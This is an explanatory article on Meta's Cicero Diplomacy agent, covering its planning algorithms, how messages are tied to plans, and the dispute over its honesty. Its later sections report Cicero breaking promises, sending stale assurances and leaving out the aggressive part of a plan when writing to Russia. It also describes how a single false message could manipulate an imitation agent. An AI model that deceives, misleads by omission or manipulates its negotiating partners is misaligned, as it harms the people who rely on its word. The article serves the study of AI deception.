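# Meta's Cicero: a narrow Diplomacy agent, its honesty and the sources of manipulation

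## Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Cicero is an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then move all at once. It reads and writes ordinary English. A research team at Meta built it and published it in November 2022. Between 19 August and 13 October 2022 it played 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Meta had not told the other players that one of them was a machine. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced the system in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, where they wrote that they had controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed transcripts from the same experiment in *AI Deception* and called Cicero "an expert liar" that engaged in "premeditated deception".

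The two groups disagree partly about what happened in the games and partly about what counts as deception. Their dispute has lasted and interests people outside the hobby because Cicero can persuade people even though it can only play Diplomacy.

### The rules

Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy, and the online archive *Diplomacy Rules* holds a version of his rules with a 1959 copyright. Play begins in 1901 on a map of Europe divided into 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. Each player runs one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Centers are the score, and a power can keep one unit (an army or a fleet) for each center it holds, so gaining centers helps it capture more. Russia starts with four centers and every other power with three, which leaves 12 unowned. A player who reaches 18 wins outright.

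The draw that assigns the powers is the only element of chance in Diplomacy, according to the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023). All units have equal strength, and no region can hold more than one. Each turn begins with negotiation, after which each player secretly writes an order for every unit. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring region, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, carry an army across the water. All players then reveal their orders at the same time. Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. After the fall turn, players count their centers, adding units if they have gained centers and removing units if they have lost them.

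Players may say anything during the negotiation, and nothing they say or sign binds them. In the online games that Cicero played, players negotiated privately in pairs during a five-minute period each turn. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) says that players usually discuss planned orders, truces, promises about later turns, other players' trustworthiness and guesses about a third player's plans. Lying is an ordinary part of these negotiations. A rulebook diagram explaining how a stationary unit blocks those behind it has a Russian player who told Germany that he would leave Prussia and then stayed there.

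### A move that needs an ally

Because all units are equally strong, a single unit attacking another causes a standoff, and neither moves. An attack succeeds only with more support than the defense has, so a player with too few units in the right place needs support from another player's units.

Suppose it is a fall turn. Austria has an army in Bohemia and wants Munich, a German supply center with a German army in it. Italy has an army in Tyrolia, which borders both Munich and Vienna. Vienna is one of Austria's own centers, and it is empty because Austria has sent its armies forward.

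If Austria's army in Bohemia attacks the German army in Munich without support, the attack fails. If Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to support the attack, Austria has a strength of two against one, so the German army has to leave and Austria takes Munich. Italy's army gives up its own move to provide this support, so Italy will usually ask for a favor in return. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues illustrate their system with a trade of this kind, in which Cicero, playing Austria, asks Italy for support into Bohemia, and Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return.

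Suppose Italy promises the support but instead orders its army from Tyrolia to Vienna. Austria's attack on Munich fails without the support, and the Italian army takes Vienna, an undefended center. Diplomacy players call this a stab. Because all orders are revealed simultaneously, Austria learns of it too late to respond. Austria could have protected Vienna by ordering its army in Bohemia back there to block the Italian army, but then Germany would have kept Munich. Austria can't take Munich without exposing Vienna to the same nearby army that makes Italy a useful ally.

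Players cannot simply avoid such situations. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) points out that the game's design makes victory unlikely without help from others.

### How the score works

Most games end without anyone reaching 18 centers. Cicero's league games stopped at the end of the game year 1908, and the organizers then applied sum-of-squares scoring. If player *i* holds *C_i* centers, the score is

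score of player *i* = *C_i*² / (*C_1*² + *C_2*² + … + *C_7*²)

An outright winner gets 100% and everyone else gets nothing. Otherwise, scores are proportional to the square of each player's number of centers. This favors the leaders, because a player with ten centers scores four times as much as a player with five in the same game.

The scores show what the Italian player in the example could gain or lose. Suppose that six powers hold five centers each and Turkey holds four before the turn, and that the game ends right after that turn. Austria orders the attack on Munich in every row.

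| Order for the Italian army in Tyrolia | Austria | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 5 centers, 15.1% | 5 centers, 15.1% | 5 centers, 15.1% |
| Support Austria into Munich | 6 centers, 21.4% | 5 centers, 14.9% | 4 centers, 9.5% |
| Move to Vienna | 4 centers, 9.5% | 6 centers, 21.4% | 5 centers, 14.9% |

Keeping the promise lowers Italy's score slightly, while breaking it adds more than six points. In the middle of a game, the most important consideration would be whether Austria will be a grateful ally or an enemy with a grudge the next year, but this no longer matters on the last turn. The league also hid usernames during play, so players had little reputation to lose from one game to the next. Promises therefore become weaker as a known end date approaches, whether people or machines make them.

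The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so their average is one seventh, or about 14.3%. Researchers use that figure to mark average performance. *DipLLM* (2025), a paper on a later Diplomacy system, draws it as the line of equal performance when one agent plays against six copies of Cicero.

### Why talk is worth something here

In chess, whatever helps one player hurts the other by the same amount. If my opponent tells me her plans, either the information is false or she doesn't expect it to hurt her, so I do best to ignore her and look at the board. Poker players bluff, but with their bets. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues class chess, Go and poker as purely adversarial games in which communication has no value.

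Diplomacy scores also sum to a constant, so the seven players can't all gain at once, but any two can gain together by taking from the other five. Italy may have good reason to believe Austria's proposal about Munich, since Austria wants the help and may intend to return the favor. Game theorists call such a game mixed-motive because two players' interests partly align and partly conflict, in a balance that shifts from turn to turn.

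This undermines the method behind most earlier successes of AI in games. Explaining why requires three terms. A *policy* is a probability distribution over the actions a player might take in a given situation, such as a 70% chance that Italy supports Austria and a 30% chance that it moves to Vienna. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how well a player will do from a given position, measured in Cicero by the player's final score. In *self-play*, an agent improves its policy and value function by repeatedly playing against copies of itself and reinforcing what worked.

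In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play algorithms are mathematically guaranteed, given enough computation, to converge on a policy that will not lose on average in a balanced game against any opponent. Self-play still produces strong programs. In October 2026, Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) relayed the news that a program called Ataraxos, after 163 million games against itself, had beaten the four-time Stratego world champion by 15 wins to one, with four draws.

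The guarantee no longer holds once players need each other's cooperation, because there are many workable ways to cooperate and people use only some of them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) observes, for example, that agents left to invent their own means of communication would almost certainly not arrive at English. The same problem arises without language. DORA, an earlier Meta agent, learned by self-play alone and became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, it did well among copies of itself but poorly among agents that played like humans.

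Cicero therefore had to learn from people as well as from itself. Its messages come from a *language model*, a neural network that learns to predict text and can then generate it. Meta's team started with a fairly small model that had 2.7 billion adjustable parameters and was already trained on text from the internet. They then *fine-tuned* it, which means they trained it further on narrower data, using 40,408 games from the site webDiplomacy.net with about 12.9 million messages between players.

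### The system and the dispute, 2019 to 2026

Programmers had worked on Diplomacy for decades before Cicero, mostly with hand-written rules, but their programs played far worse than humans, as *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* recounts. The turning point was DipNet, a 2019 neural network that imitated human moves. DipNet and its successors played no-press Diplomacy, the variant without messages. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes one of them, SearchBot, which ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on webDiplomacy.net. By October 2022, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues had reported a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants in which two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, had the best average scores among everyone who played more than two games. Playing well without messages was therefore largely a solved problem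 before Cicero appeared. Negotiation was still unsolved, and Noam Brown, one of Cicero's makers, had expected in 2019 that it would take ten years.

Meta announced Cicero on 22 November 2022. Outside researchers were impressed, though not uniformly. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a news report from the following week, quotes Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating agents. He called the work important but doubted how much the dialogue, as opposed to the strategy, had contributed. The report also raised the possibility that similar agents could run scams or sway political views. Communications of the ACM published a commentary on whether a system capable of deception created a new kind of risk.

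Park and colleagues directly accused Cicero of dishonesty in August 2023. The general press picked up the charge the next year, when Meta told The Washington Times (2024) that it had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy. That reply gives a reason not to worry if Cicero deceived people, but doesn't settle whether it did. In August 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues published *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a study of two dozen new games between people and Cicero. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed humans but had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

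Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for deception since. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception.

### Breadth, skill and agency

Meta's reply in 2024 relied on the fact that Cicero only plays Diplomacy. This describes the system's breadth, which is separate from how capable it is or how autonomously it acts, though it is easily mistaken for a claim about either.

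A system is *narrow* if its makers built it for one domain and it cannot act in any other. Park and colleagues distinguish special-use systems, in which they include Cicero, from general-purpose ones such as large language models. *Capability* is a system's level of skill at a task, regardless of its range of tasks. A pocket calculator is extremely narrow but multiplies better than any human. *Agency* is the degree to which a system selects its actions for their predicted effect on a goal, without a person directing each step. The calculator has no agency, but a weak chess program has some, because it selects each move for its predicted effect, even if the prediction is wrong. A language model that answers isolated questions may have very little agency, even if the questions cover every subject.

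Agency in this sense doesn't imply consciousness, and it comes in degrees. *The evolution of deception* distinguishes tools that humans use, agents that learn a deceptive policy and apply it mindlessly, and agents that could deliberate about deceiving someone.

Cicero has an unusual combination of narrowness, skill and agency. It is about as narrow as a system that converses in English can be, and Meta AI (2022) described it at launch as "only capable of playing Diplomacy". It is highly skilled at the game and has a good deal of agency within it, since it chooses moves for their expected value and ties its messages to those moves, without anyone approving each one. However, it does not look far ahead in conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note that it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over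 the rest of the game.

Brown, Dinan and colleagues, who built Cicero, wrote that any manipulation by it was limited to plans in a board game. In the same passage, they imagined the technique being used elsewhere to teach someone a skill or defraud someone of money. Does the risk of manipulation come from a system's breadth, its skill, or its choosing words for their effect on a goal? And how much of that risk does confining a system to one game remove?

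## How Cicero chooses its moves

Cicero has a planner that chooses moves and a separate part that writes messages. The planner also supplies the plan that each message is about, so it largely determines whether Cicero does what it told another player it would do. Its design responds to two earlier failures. Agents that learned only by playing against themselves could not work with people, and models that only copied people were easy to fool.

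### Why self-play fails with human partners

DORA, the self-play agent from the previous section, is the clearest case of the first failure. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) had one copy of it play against six copies of SearchBot, which had learned from human games. DORA averaged 11.0%, below the 14.3% expected if the two agents performed equally. A lone SearchBot against six copies of DORA also fell short, averaging only 1.1%.

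The researchers also trained DORA a second time, changing only the random seed, and the two versions couldn't play well together either. One averaged 7.5% against six copies of the other, and the second averaged 3.2% against six copies of the first.

Support orders help explain why. A support order does nothing unless it matches the exact move the other player makes. If France and Germany want to attack a third power together, they must agree on who attacks, who supports and where. Several arrangements may work equally well, and each is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone. Self-play settles on one of them, and an agent that always follows it will fail to coordinate with partners who follow another.

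DORA did no better with people. In the 2022 tournament that Diplodocus won, DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players, who didn't know which agent was which, to review the agents' games. One expert thought DORA didn't allow for vindictiveness. When playing Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another noticed that it attacked too many players at once without accounting for how they would turn against it.

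Starting ordinary self-play from human play improved an agent's predictions of human orders, but not enough. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* measured how often an agent's most probable order matched the one a human had given. The rate was 29.1% for DORA and 37.8% for a related agent that began from human games. This is a serious weakness in Diplomacy, where a plan often depends on guessing an ally's order correctly.

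### Why imitation is gullible

An alternative is *behavioral cloning*, training a model to predict what a human player would do in a given situation. Cicero has such a model, which takes both the conversation and the board as input. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues call this approach brittle on its own, because the model may learn accidental correlations between what people say and what they do.

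The supplement to Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) gives an example. England can convoy an army (carry it by sea), and the imitation model gives about a 94% chance that England will convoy it to Norway, the natural continuation of its opening. Russia would much prefer that the army go to Belgium. In a message, Russia thanks England for agreeing to convoy the army there, although England has not agreed to do so. The model then gives an 85% chance that England will convoy the army to Belgium.

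The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which human players mostly write such messages after a real agreement. The agreement causes both the thanks and the move, so the two tend to occur together. The model learns this correlation but not its cause. Meta (2022) described the same weakness in its announcement, using the example of a player who is glad that "we agreed" that the agent will leave Paris. An agent that simply played the move its imitation model rated most likely might then leave Paris even if this were an obvious blunder.

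A person could manipulate such an agent with one sentence. Ignoring messages would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't coordinate with anyone. Cicero needed to use conversation as evidence about what people will do while still checking whether a proposed move made sense.

### Planning with an anchor

The solution was piKL, an algorithm that *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* introduced for the game without messages. It begins with the imitation model's prediction for each player, called the *anchor policy* and written τ. It then assumes that each player wants a high expected score but also wants to stay close to the anchor. If π is the policy a player adopts, the player's modified utility is

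*U*(π) = expected score of π − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(π ‖ τ) = sum over all actions *a* of π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))

It is zero when the two policies are identical and becomes large when π puts weight on actions that are very unlikely under τ. The anchor strength λ sets how much expected score a player would give up to stay close to the anchor. When λ is very large, the player follows the anchor, and when λ = 0, the player considers only expected score.

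The algorithm works in rounds. In each round it calculates *Q*(*a*), the expected score of each action given the current prediction of everyone else's play, and forms a new policy:

new π(*a*) is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ)

Cicero then averages this policy with those from earlier rounds, weighting each round equally. All the players' policies change together, each adjusting to the others, and converge to an equilibrium of the modified game.

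A single round shows how λ works. Suppose Italy has promised to support Austria into Munich. Given the conversation, the anchor assigns a probability of 80% to the promised support and 20% to a move to Vienna. The support has an expected score of 0.10 and the move to Vienna has 0.16. The move scores 0.06 higher, so the update multiplies its weight relative to the support by exp(0.06/λ).

| λ | Factor in favor of Vienna | Support Austria | Move to Vienna |
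|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.03 | 7.39 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.001 | about 10²⁶ | almost 0 | almost 1 |

At λ = 0.3 the difference in score barely changes the prediction, and at λ = 0.001 the anchor hardly matters. The middle row is a compromise between score and anchor. Its expected score is 0.139, or 0.125 after the penalty of 0.014. Following the anchor exactly would leave 0.112. Moving to Vienna every time would also leave 0.112, after a penalty of 0.048.

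A good plan has to take other players' habits into account, and in no-press Diplomacy an agent could stay moderately close to human habits without losing strength. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat planning without an anchor by about 5% in score and about 6% in accuracy.

In their paper on Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a probability distribution over several values, calling the result DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"). Because an agent can't know in advance whether another player will play conventionally or pursue every advantage, DiL-piKL treats each value of λ as a type of player and draws a new one for each player in every round. For most of the game, Diplodocus used values between 0.0001 and 0.1 to predict what everyone would do, but chose its own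 move with λ = 0.0001. It therefore planned for a mixture of conventional and opportunistic players while being about as opportunistic as the mixture allowed. The algorithm assumes that the other players don't know this.

The experts' reviews suggest how such an agent looks to other players. One expert liked a version called Diplodocus-Low best as a partner, but complained that it seemed to reassess its alliances every turn and so sometimes lost the goodwill it had built up. The same expert reviewed BRBot, which had trained against opponents that followed pure imitation, with no anchor on its own play. BRBot kept making supportive moves toward all the other powers while remaining ready to stab them, which the expert found "a little duplicitous". The other two experts thought many of its support orders were random or nonsensical, so this is weak evidence of any strategy. Neither agent could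 send messages, so any tendency to court allies and then drop them must have come from how it chose moves.

### Self-play that stays close to human play

The update needs expected scores, which come from the value function. Human games alone were not enough to train a good value function, because the webDiplomacy data contained only about 100,000 final outcomes, and a final outcome is weak evidence of how good a position was several game years earlier. Meta therefore used self-play, but kept it close to human play throughout.

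Private conversation made this harder because players who talk to each other coordinate their moves, and generating conversations for a huge number of practice games would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The team instead relied on how conversation affects the moves themselves. When France and Germany reach a private agreement, their orders tend to fit together, so a model that learns the orders of all seven players jointly also learns which combinations people tend to arrange, even if it never reads a message.

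Their version of the algorithm, CoShar piKL (for "correlated and shared"), therefore has one anchor for everybody's moves together instead of a separate anchor for each player. If *a* is now a full set of moves by all the players, then

new π(*a*) is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(sum over players *i* of *Q_i*(*a_i*) / λ)

This would be ordinary piKL if the players' moves in the anchor were independent. The full method was impossible to run because seven players with 35 possible actions each have more than ten billion combinations. During training, the team approximated it by sampling joint moves, with λ = 0.03. As practice games accumulated, they trained one network to predict the resulting joint policy and another to predict the players' expected final scores. They kept the human anchor fixed throughout to keep self-play from drifting into its own conventions, as DORA's had.

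### One turn, step by step

During a league game, the planner went through four steps and repeated the process whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

The planner first listed possible actions, where an action is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units. A player may have more than 10²⁰ of these, too many to check. For each player, the planner sampled 30 actions from the anchor policy, which takes the conversation into account. It also took up to 1,024 samples from the policy learned in self-play, which ignores the conversation, and kept the 30 most likely. This second source could contribute strong moves that people rarely think of. Of the 60 actions, the planner then kept the 35 most likely under the anchor policy.

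Second, it predicted each opponent's moves separately. For each of the six, it ran 256 rounds of DiL-piKL between Cicero and that opponent, and took the other five players' moves from the self-play policy. In each round it drew the two players' anchor strengths from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Predicting in pairs accounts for conversations being private. If Cicero is playing Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, the prediction for France should not change, because France hasn't heard about it.

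Brown and colleagues also adjusted the anchor strengths to the situation. They raised the strengths when the outcome was uncertain, because they had informally observed that people then seem less sensitive to small differences in value, and lowered them when the outcome was nearly settled. On the first turn they multiplied the strengths by ten to make Cicero's openings as varied as those of human players.

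Third, the planner put the separate predictions together. Suppose that Germany has privately agreed to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero doesn't know which. Separate predictions might give each country a 50% chance of choosing each region. Treating these as independent would have France attack one region while Germany supports an attack on the other half of the time, which two allies who have just talked would avoid. To correct for this, the planner sampled 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves and weighted each one by

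probability under the joint self-play policy / product of the separate self-play probabilities

If that policy always matched the two countries' moves, a matching combination would have a probability of 0.5. The product of the two moves' separate probabilities would be 0.25, so the combination would have a weight of two. A mismatched combination would have a weight of zero.

Finally, Cicero chose its own action. It took whichever one had the highest value of

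expected score of *a* + 0.003 × ln τ(*a*)

where the expected score is the average over the reweighted combinations and τ(*a*) is the probability that the anchor gives to the action after reading the conversation. When the negotiation period ended, Cicero submitted its most recent choice. A promise that matched the plan when Cicero made it could therefore conflict with the final orders, if a later message from anyone had changed the predictions.

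An example from Bakhtin and colleagues shows how the steps work together. Cicero, playing France, has proposed to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, the planner predicts with 85% probability that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and Cicero withdraws its own fleet and begins moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero after being attacked all game, the planner predicts an English attack with about 90% probability, and Cicero attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place because moving them would leave it too exposed.

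Cicero reached the third answer without judging whether England was lying. It has no component that classifies incoming messages as true or false during planning. The planner only estimates how likely people are to act in a certain way after such a conversation, and whether a different action would benefit them more.

### The price of breaking a promise

The final formula makes it possible to calculate what a promise is worth to Cicero. Suppose that it has told Austria that it will support the attack on Munich, and that the conversation makes breaking the promise 100 times less likely than keeping it, according to the anchor. Cicero will break the promise if

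expected score of breaking it − expected score of keeping it > 0.003 × ln(100) ≈ 0.014

That is about a tenth of the average score of 0.143. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the penalty for breaking a much stronger commitment is only slightly larger. It grows by about 0.007 for each further factor of ten between the anchor's probabilities of keeping and breaking the promise, and would be only 0.041 even if keeping it were a million times more likely.

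In Italy's last-turn choice from the previous section, moving to Vienna was worth about 0.065 more than supporting Austria. The conversation would outweigh that difference only if it made the move to Vienna about three billion times less likely than the promised support. When two actions are nearly equal in value, the conversation determines which one Cicero chooses, an effect Brown and colleagues attribute to the small λ. MetaAI_Official, the Cicero team's account, confirmed on Reddit in December 2022 that the system always tries to maximize its own score, subject to the penalty for straying from human-like play. If every action has the same expected value, for example because Cicero is bound to lose, it plays as a person might, which can include retaliating against whoever attacked it.

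This small λ also protects Cicero from the false thank-you message. After Russia's message, the anchor gives Belgium 85% and Norway at most 15%. If Norway has fallen to 1%, the pull toward Belgium is 0.003 × ln(85), or about 0.013, so Russia's trick can change Cicero's move only if the two convoys are almost equally good. By this calculation, planning limits the damage to positions where the choice between them matters little, although Brown and colleagues write that it eliminates the weakness. A larger λ would have made Cicero's promises more binding but also made Cicero easier to fool, because real promises and false claims about them both affect the choice only by changing the anchor's probabilities.

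Cicero also expected other players to be bound more tightly by conversation than it was. Of the six anchor strengths it used to predict people, four were well above 0.003, one was almost equal to it and one was below it. At the highest, 0.3, the penalty for breaking the 100-to-1 promise would be 1.38, more than the score for winning the game. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they wanted dialogue to inform Cicero's expectations of others while leaving it free to depart from the usual human move when that move was poor.

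The factor of 100 is only an illustration, and the real ratio depends on the position and the conversation, so one can't tell from the calculation how often Cicero broke its word. The penalty applies to any action that people would be unlikely to take, including harmless ones, and not specifically to broken promises. The anchor was trained on games in which people sometimes betrayed each other, so breaking a promise may carry no penalty in a position where human players usually betray their ally.

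If the anchor gives a betrayal too low a probability, the betrayal will not be among the 35 actions on the list, and Cicero can't choose it however large the gain. On the first turn, the tenfold increase in anchor strength seems to have applied to Cicero's own choice too, which would raise the gain needed to break the 100-to-1 promise to about 0.14. The formula still contains no rule against breaking a promise, so Cicero keeps one when that is the better move or close to it.

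### Trust and reputation

Human players may also keep a promise because they might need the same ally next year. Cicero's planner could account for this only through the expected score, which relies on a value function that does not take the dialogue as input. The function's inputs are the current board, the previous board, recent orders and a few facts about the game, such as the season and the scoring system.

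Suppose Italy moves to Vienna and takes the center from Austria. The value function estimates Italy's prospects from the resulting position. Because it learned from play that stays close to human habits, its estimate may well reflect people's tendency to fight back when attacked. But the estimate is the same whether Italy had promised Austria its support or had said nothing, so it leaves out any extra anger at the broken promise and any extra trust Italy would have earned by keeping it.

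The consequences reach the planner on the next turn. The anchor policy then takes in Austria's furious messages, the earlier promise and the orders that broke it, and can predict that Austria will now be hostile. Cicero plans for that hostility, as it did when England no longer trusted it. But it can't foresee this reaction to its words when it decides whether to break the promise.

Cicero's planner has no step for identifying a player whose support Cicero will need later in the game and devising a strategy to win that player's favor, although Meta's launch announcement said Cicero could do this. The value function can rate a position highly because the players are likely to cooperate later, and the anchor can favor friendly moves because people made them in similar situations. Either could lead Cicero to treat a future ally well, but neither estimates how much that ally trusts Cicero.

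## How Cicero turns a plan into a message

The planner produces orders, such as a fleet moving from the Aegean Sea to the Ionian Sea, but the other players expect messages in English. Cicero's language model writes each message to fit the planner's plan. Meta's claim that Cicero was largely honest depends mainly on this link between plan and message. So does Cicero's ability to persuade, because the plan also includes a move for the recipient.

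Brown and colleagues give a made-up example set in the fall of 1902. In the plan, Turkey moves a fleet from the Aegean into the Ionian Sea, where there is an Italian fleet, and Austria's fleet in Greece supports the move. The accompanying message is "i want you to support me into the ION", followed by the remark that Turkey can't have Italy in the Aegean. The request comes straight from the orders, but the model has to supply the reason from the board, the conversation and what it has learned about how people argue.

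### The language model

The 2.7-billion-parameter model that Meta's team started with, R2C2, had learned from internet text by restoring passages after some of the words had been corrupted. When they fine-tuned it on the webDiplomacy games, they held back 20,563 messages for testing and used the rest. The training was ordinary imitation. For each message, it reduced

loss = − sum over *k* of ln *p*(*y_k* | *x*, *z*, earlier tokens)

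where *y_k* is the *k*th token (a word or part of a word) of the message that a person actually sent, *x* is the context and *z* is the intent. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the person's own words.

The context includes the sender's conversations with all six other players, the position, earlier orders, the game's settings and the time since the last message. It also includes the sender's skill rating from 1 to 5. During play, Cicero always set this to 5, roughly the top fifth of players, so that the model would write like them. For the first message of a game, when there was no conversation to continue, the team inserted two sample messages by Diplomacy experts. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the messages written with these samples 73% of the time.

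A model trained without the intent *z* would propose the moves people usually propose, and would presumably make false promises where people usually make them. Conditioning on *z* lets the planner determine what the message is about.

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the most likely set of actions that the sender and the recipient will take, in the current turn and several later ones, if nobody says anything more. The definition covers only these two players' actions, so if Cicero tells Italy that France is about to attack, no part of the intent corresponds to that claim. The team considered adding other players' actions or the tone of the message, but richer intents would have been harder to label and harder for the planner to choose, and might have taken the language model too far from its training data.

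### Labeling old messages

The human messages came without intents, so the team had to infer them. The orders that the two players gave at the end of the turn are unreliable labels, because the sender may have been lying or later messages may have changed the plan. For example, if a Russian player wrote that he would leave Prussia and then stayed, pairing his message with his actual order would teach the language model to promise a withdrawal when it planned to stay.

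The team instead trained a second model to predict orders from the game and the conversation. To label a message from Austria to Italy, they cut off the conversation right after that message and added two invented messages, in which Austria and Italy each tell the other "I've entered those orders." These imply that the two players have agreed, so the model predicts the orders they would give if they carried out what they had just discussed. The model used all of Austria's conversations up to that point to predict Austria's orders, but only the conversation between the two players to predict Italy's, as if Italy were coordinating with nobody else.

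The researchers tested the labels on 194 messages that they had marked by hand with the orders each one mentioned. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" corresponds to an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. They added improvements one at a time and counted how often the prediction contained the marked orders.

| Version of the labeling model | Predictions containing the marked orders |
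|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| Started from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| With the invented agreement messages | 93% |
| Trained only on turns that seemed truthful | 97% |

The test was small, so the last step corrected only about eight messages. It also provides little evidence about vague or evasive messages, because its messages could be matched to particular orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues later faced a similar problem when they compared what players said with what they did. They trained their system on messages annotated in abstract meaning representation, a formal notation for what a sentence means.

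### The lie score

To find the truthful turns, the team needed a way to detect lies without any examples that people had labeled as lies. They relied on the fact that players who have been deceived tend to complain. For each turn, they took the conversation and the position that resulted from the orders. They then used a dialogue model trained without intents to estimate how likely players were to open the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". The score was

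lie score = maximum over players *i*, *j* of [sum over accusations *m* of *P*(*i* sends *m* to *j* | new position, this turn's conversation)]

If Italy promises to support Austria and then takes Vienna, an accusation from Austria becomes much more likely, and the turn gets a high score. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores from the labeling model's training data.

The score estimates whether someone would complain, which is not quite the same as whether someone lied. It may be low for a lie that does no visible harm and high for a player who honestly changed plans after hearing from a third player. The 5% is a cutoff the team chose, not an estimate of how often people lie in Diplomacy. Scoring errors matter less for labeling than they would in a study of honesty, because any turn in which a player's orders did not match their messages is a bad example for a model that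 has to infer one from the other.

The team trained the language model itself on the full set of messages, including the lies, with labels from the second model. When a human player had falsely promised to support an attack on Munich, the label would ideally contain the promised support. This would pair the promise with the move that would fulfil it, so the language model could learn honest speech even from a lie.

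This could go wrong because the labeling model saw all of the sender's conversations. If Italy had already told Germany that it was going to take Vienna, the model might have labeled Italy's promise to Austria with the move to Vienna. Such a pair would teach the language model to make a friendly promise while planning an attack. The test on 194 messages gives only an overall error rate, so it can't show how often this happened.

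### What tied messages to the truth

During play, intents came from the planner instead of the labeling model. The planner chose a single action for Cicero, and the language model wrote its message with that action as the sender's part of the intent. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's makers, made a stronger claim in a statement quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" because its messages corresponded to its current plans.

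The honesty-oriented training taught the language model to write messages that fit a plan, using labels cleaned up so that messages and plans matched. The model was not rewarded for telling the truth or penalized for deceiving anyone. Its training also ignored how conversations turned out, so it couldn't learn that a lie had lost Cicero an ally. The reinforcement learning described in the previous section involved no messages.

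Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, and that it had learned this as the best human players do. He may be right about the performance, but the developers, not Cicero, learned this and built it into the system. Goff also noted that the language model had to overcome the many human lies in its training data, which is what the labeling was for.

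The link between plan and message was narrower than the word "honest" suggests, because the planner chose actions only for the current turn. Planning further ahead would have taken time, and the future position was very uncertain, so a model that imitated human intents filled in later turns, taking the current plan as given. If Cicero promised to help Italy the next year, the promise reflected what people tend to discuss in such a situation, not a decision by the planner.

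Cicero could also change its plan after sending a message. In the team's Reddit session, MetaAI_Official acknowledged that Cicero didn't always follow through but said it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Goff added that it had only ever "lied" by accident. *We need to talk about Cicero* objects that consistency at the moment of sending is too weak a requirement, because a system could meet it with every message and still mislead someone over the course of a conversation.

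The link between plan and message was even weaker in the league games. To reply within the five-minute negotiation periods, Cicero used a separate machine for its conversation with each opponent and another to update its orders, all working independently. Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds, and a message from a third player didn't interrupt it. Brown and colleagues note that messages could therefore be slightly out of date relative to Cicero's other conversations. For example, Cicero might assure Austria of its support just after a message from Germany had changed its plan.

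Cicero also did not automatically send a correction when its plan changed. The model that decided whether to write to someone received the conversation and the board position but not Cicero's intents. The team added rules that made Cicero try to write to every player each turn during the first two game years, and later to any player it initially planned to cooperate with. Neither rule required it to tell an ally that it had dropped a plan.

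A message can also fit the plan but leave out the part that matters most to the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues show what Cicero, playing England, might write in the same position under different plans. In one plan, England convoys an army to Norway and sends a fleet to the Barents Sea, an aggressive move against Russia. The sample message to Germany mentions both moves, but the one to Russia only asks whether Russia would mind an English army in Norway. Russia gets the same question under another plan without the Barents Sea move, so it couldn't have told from the question which plan England had.

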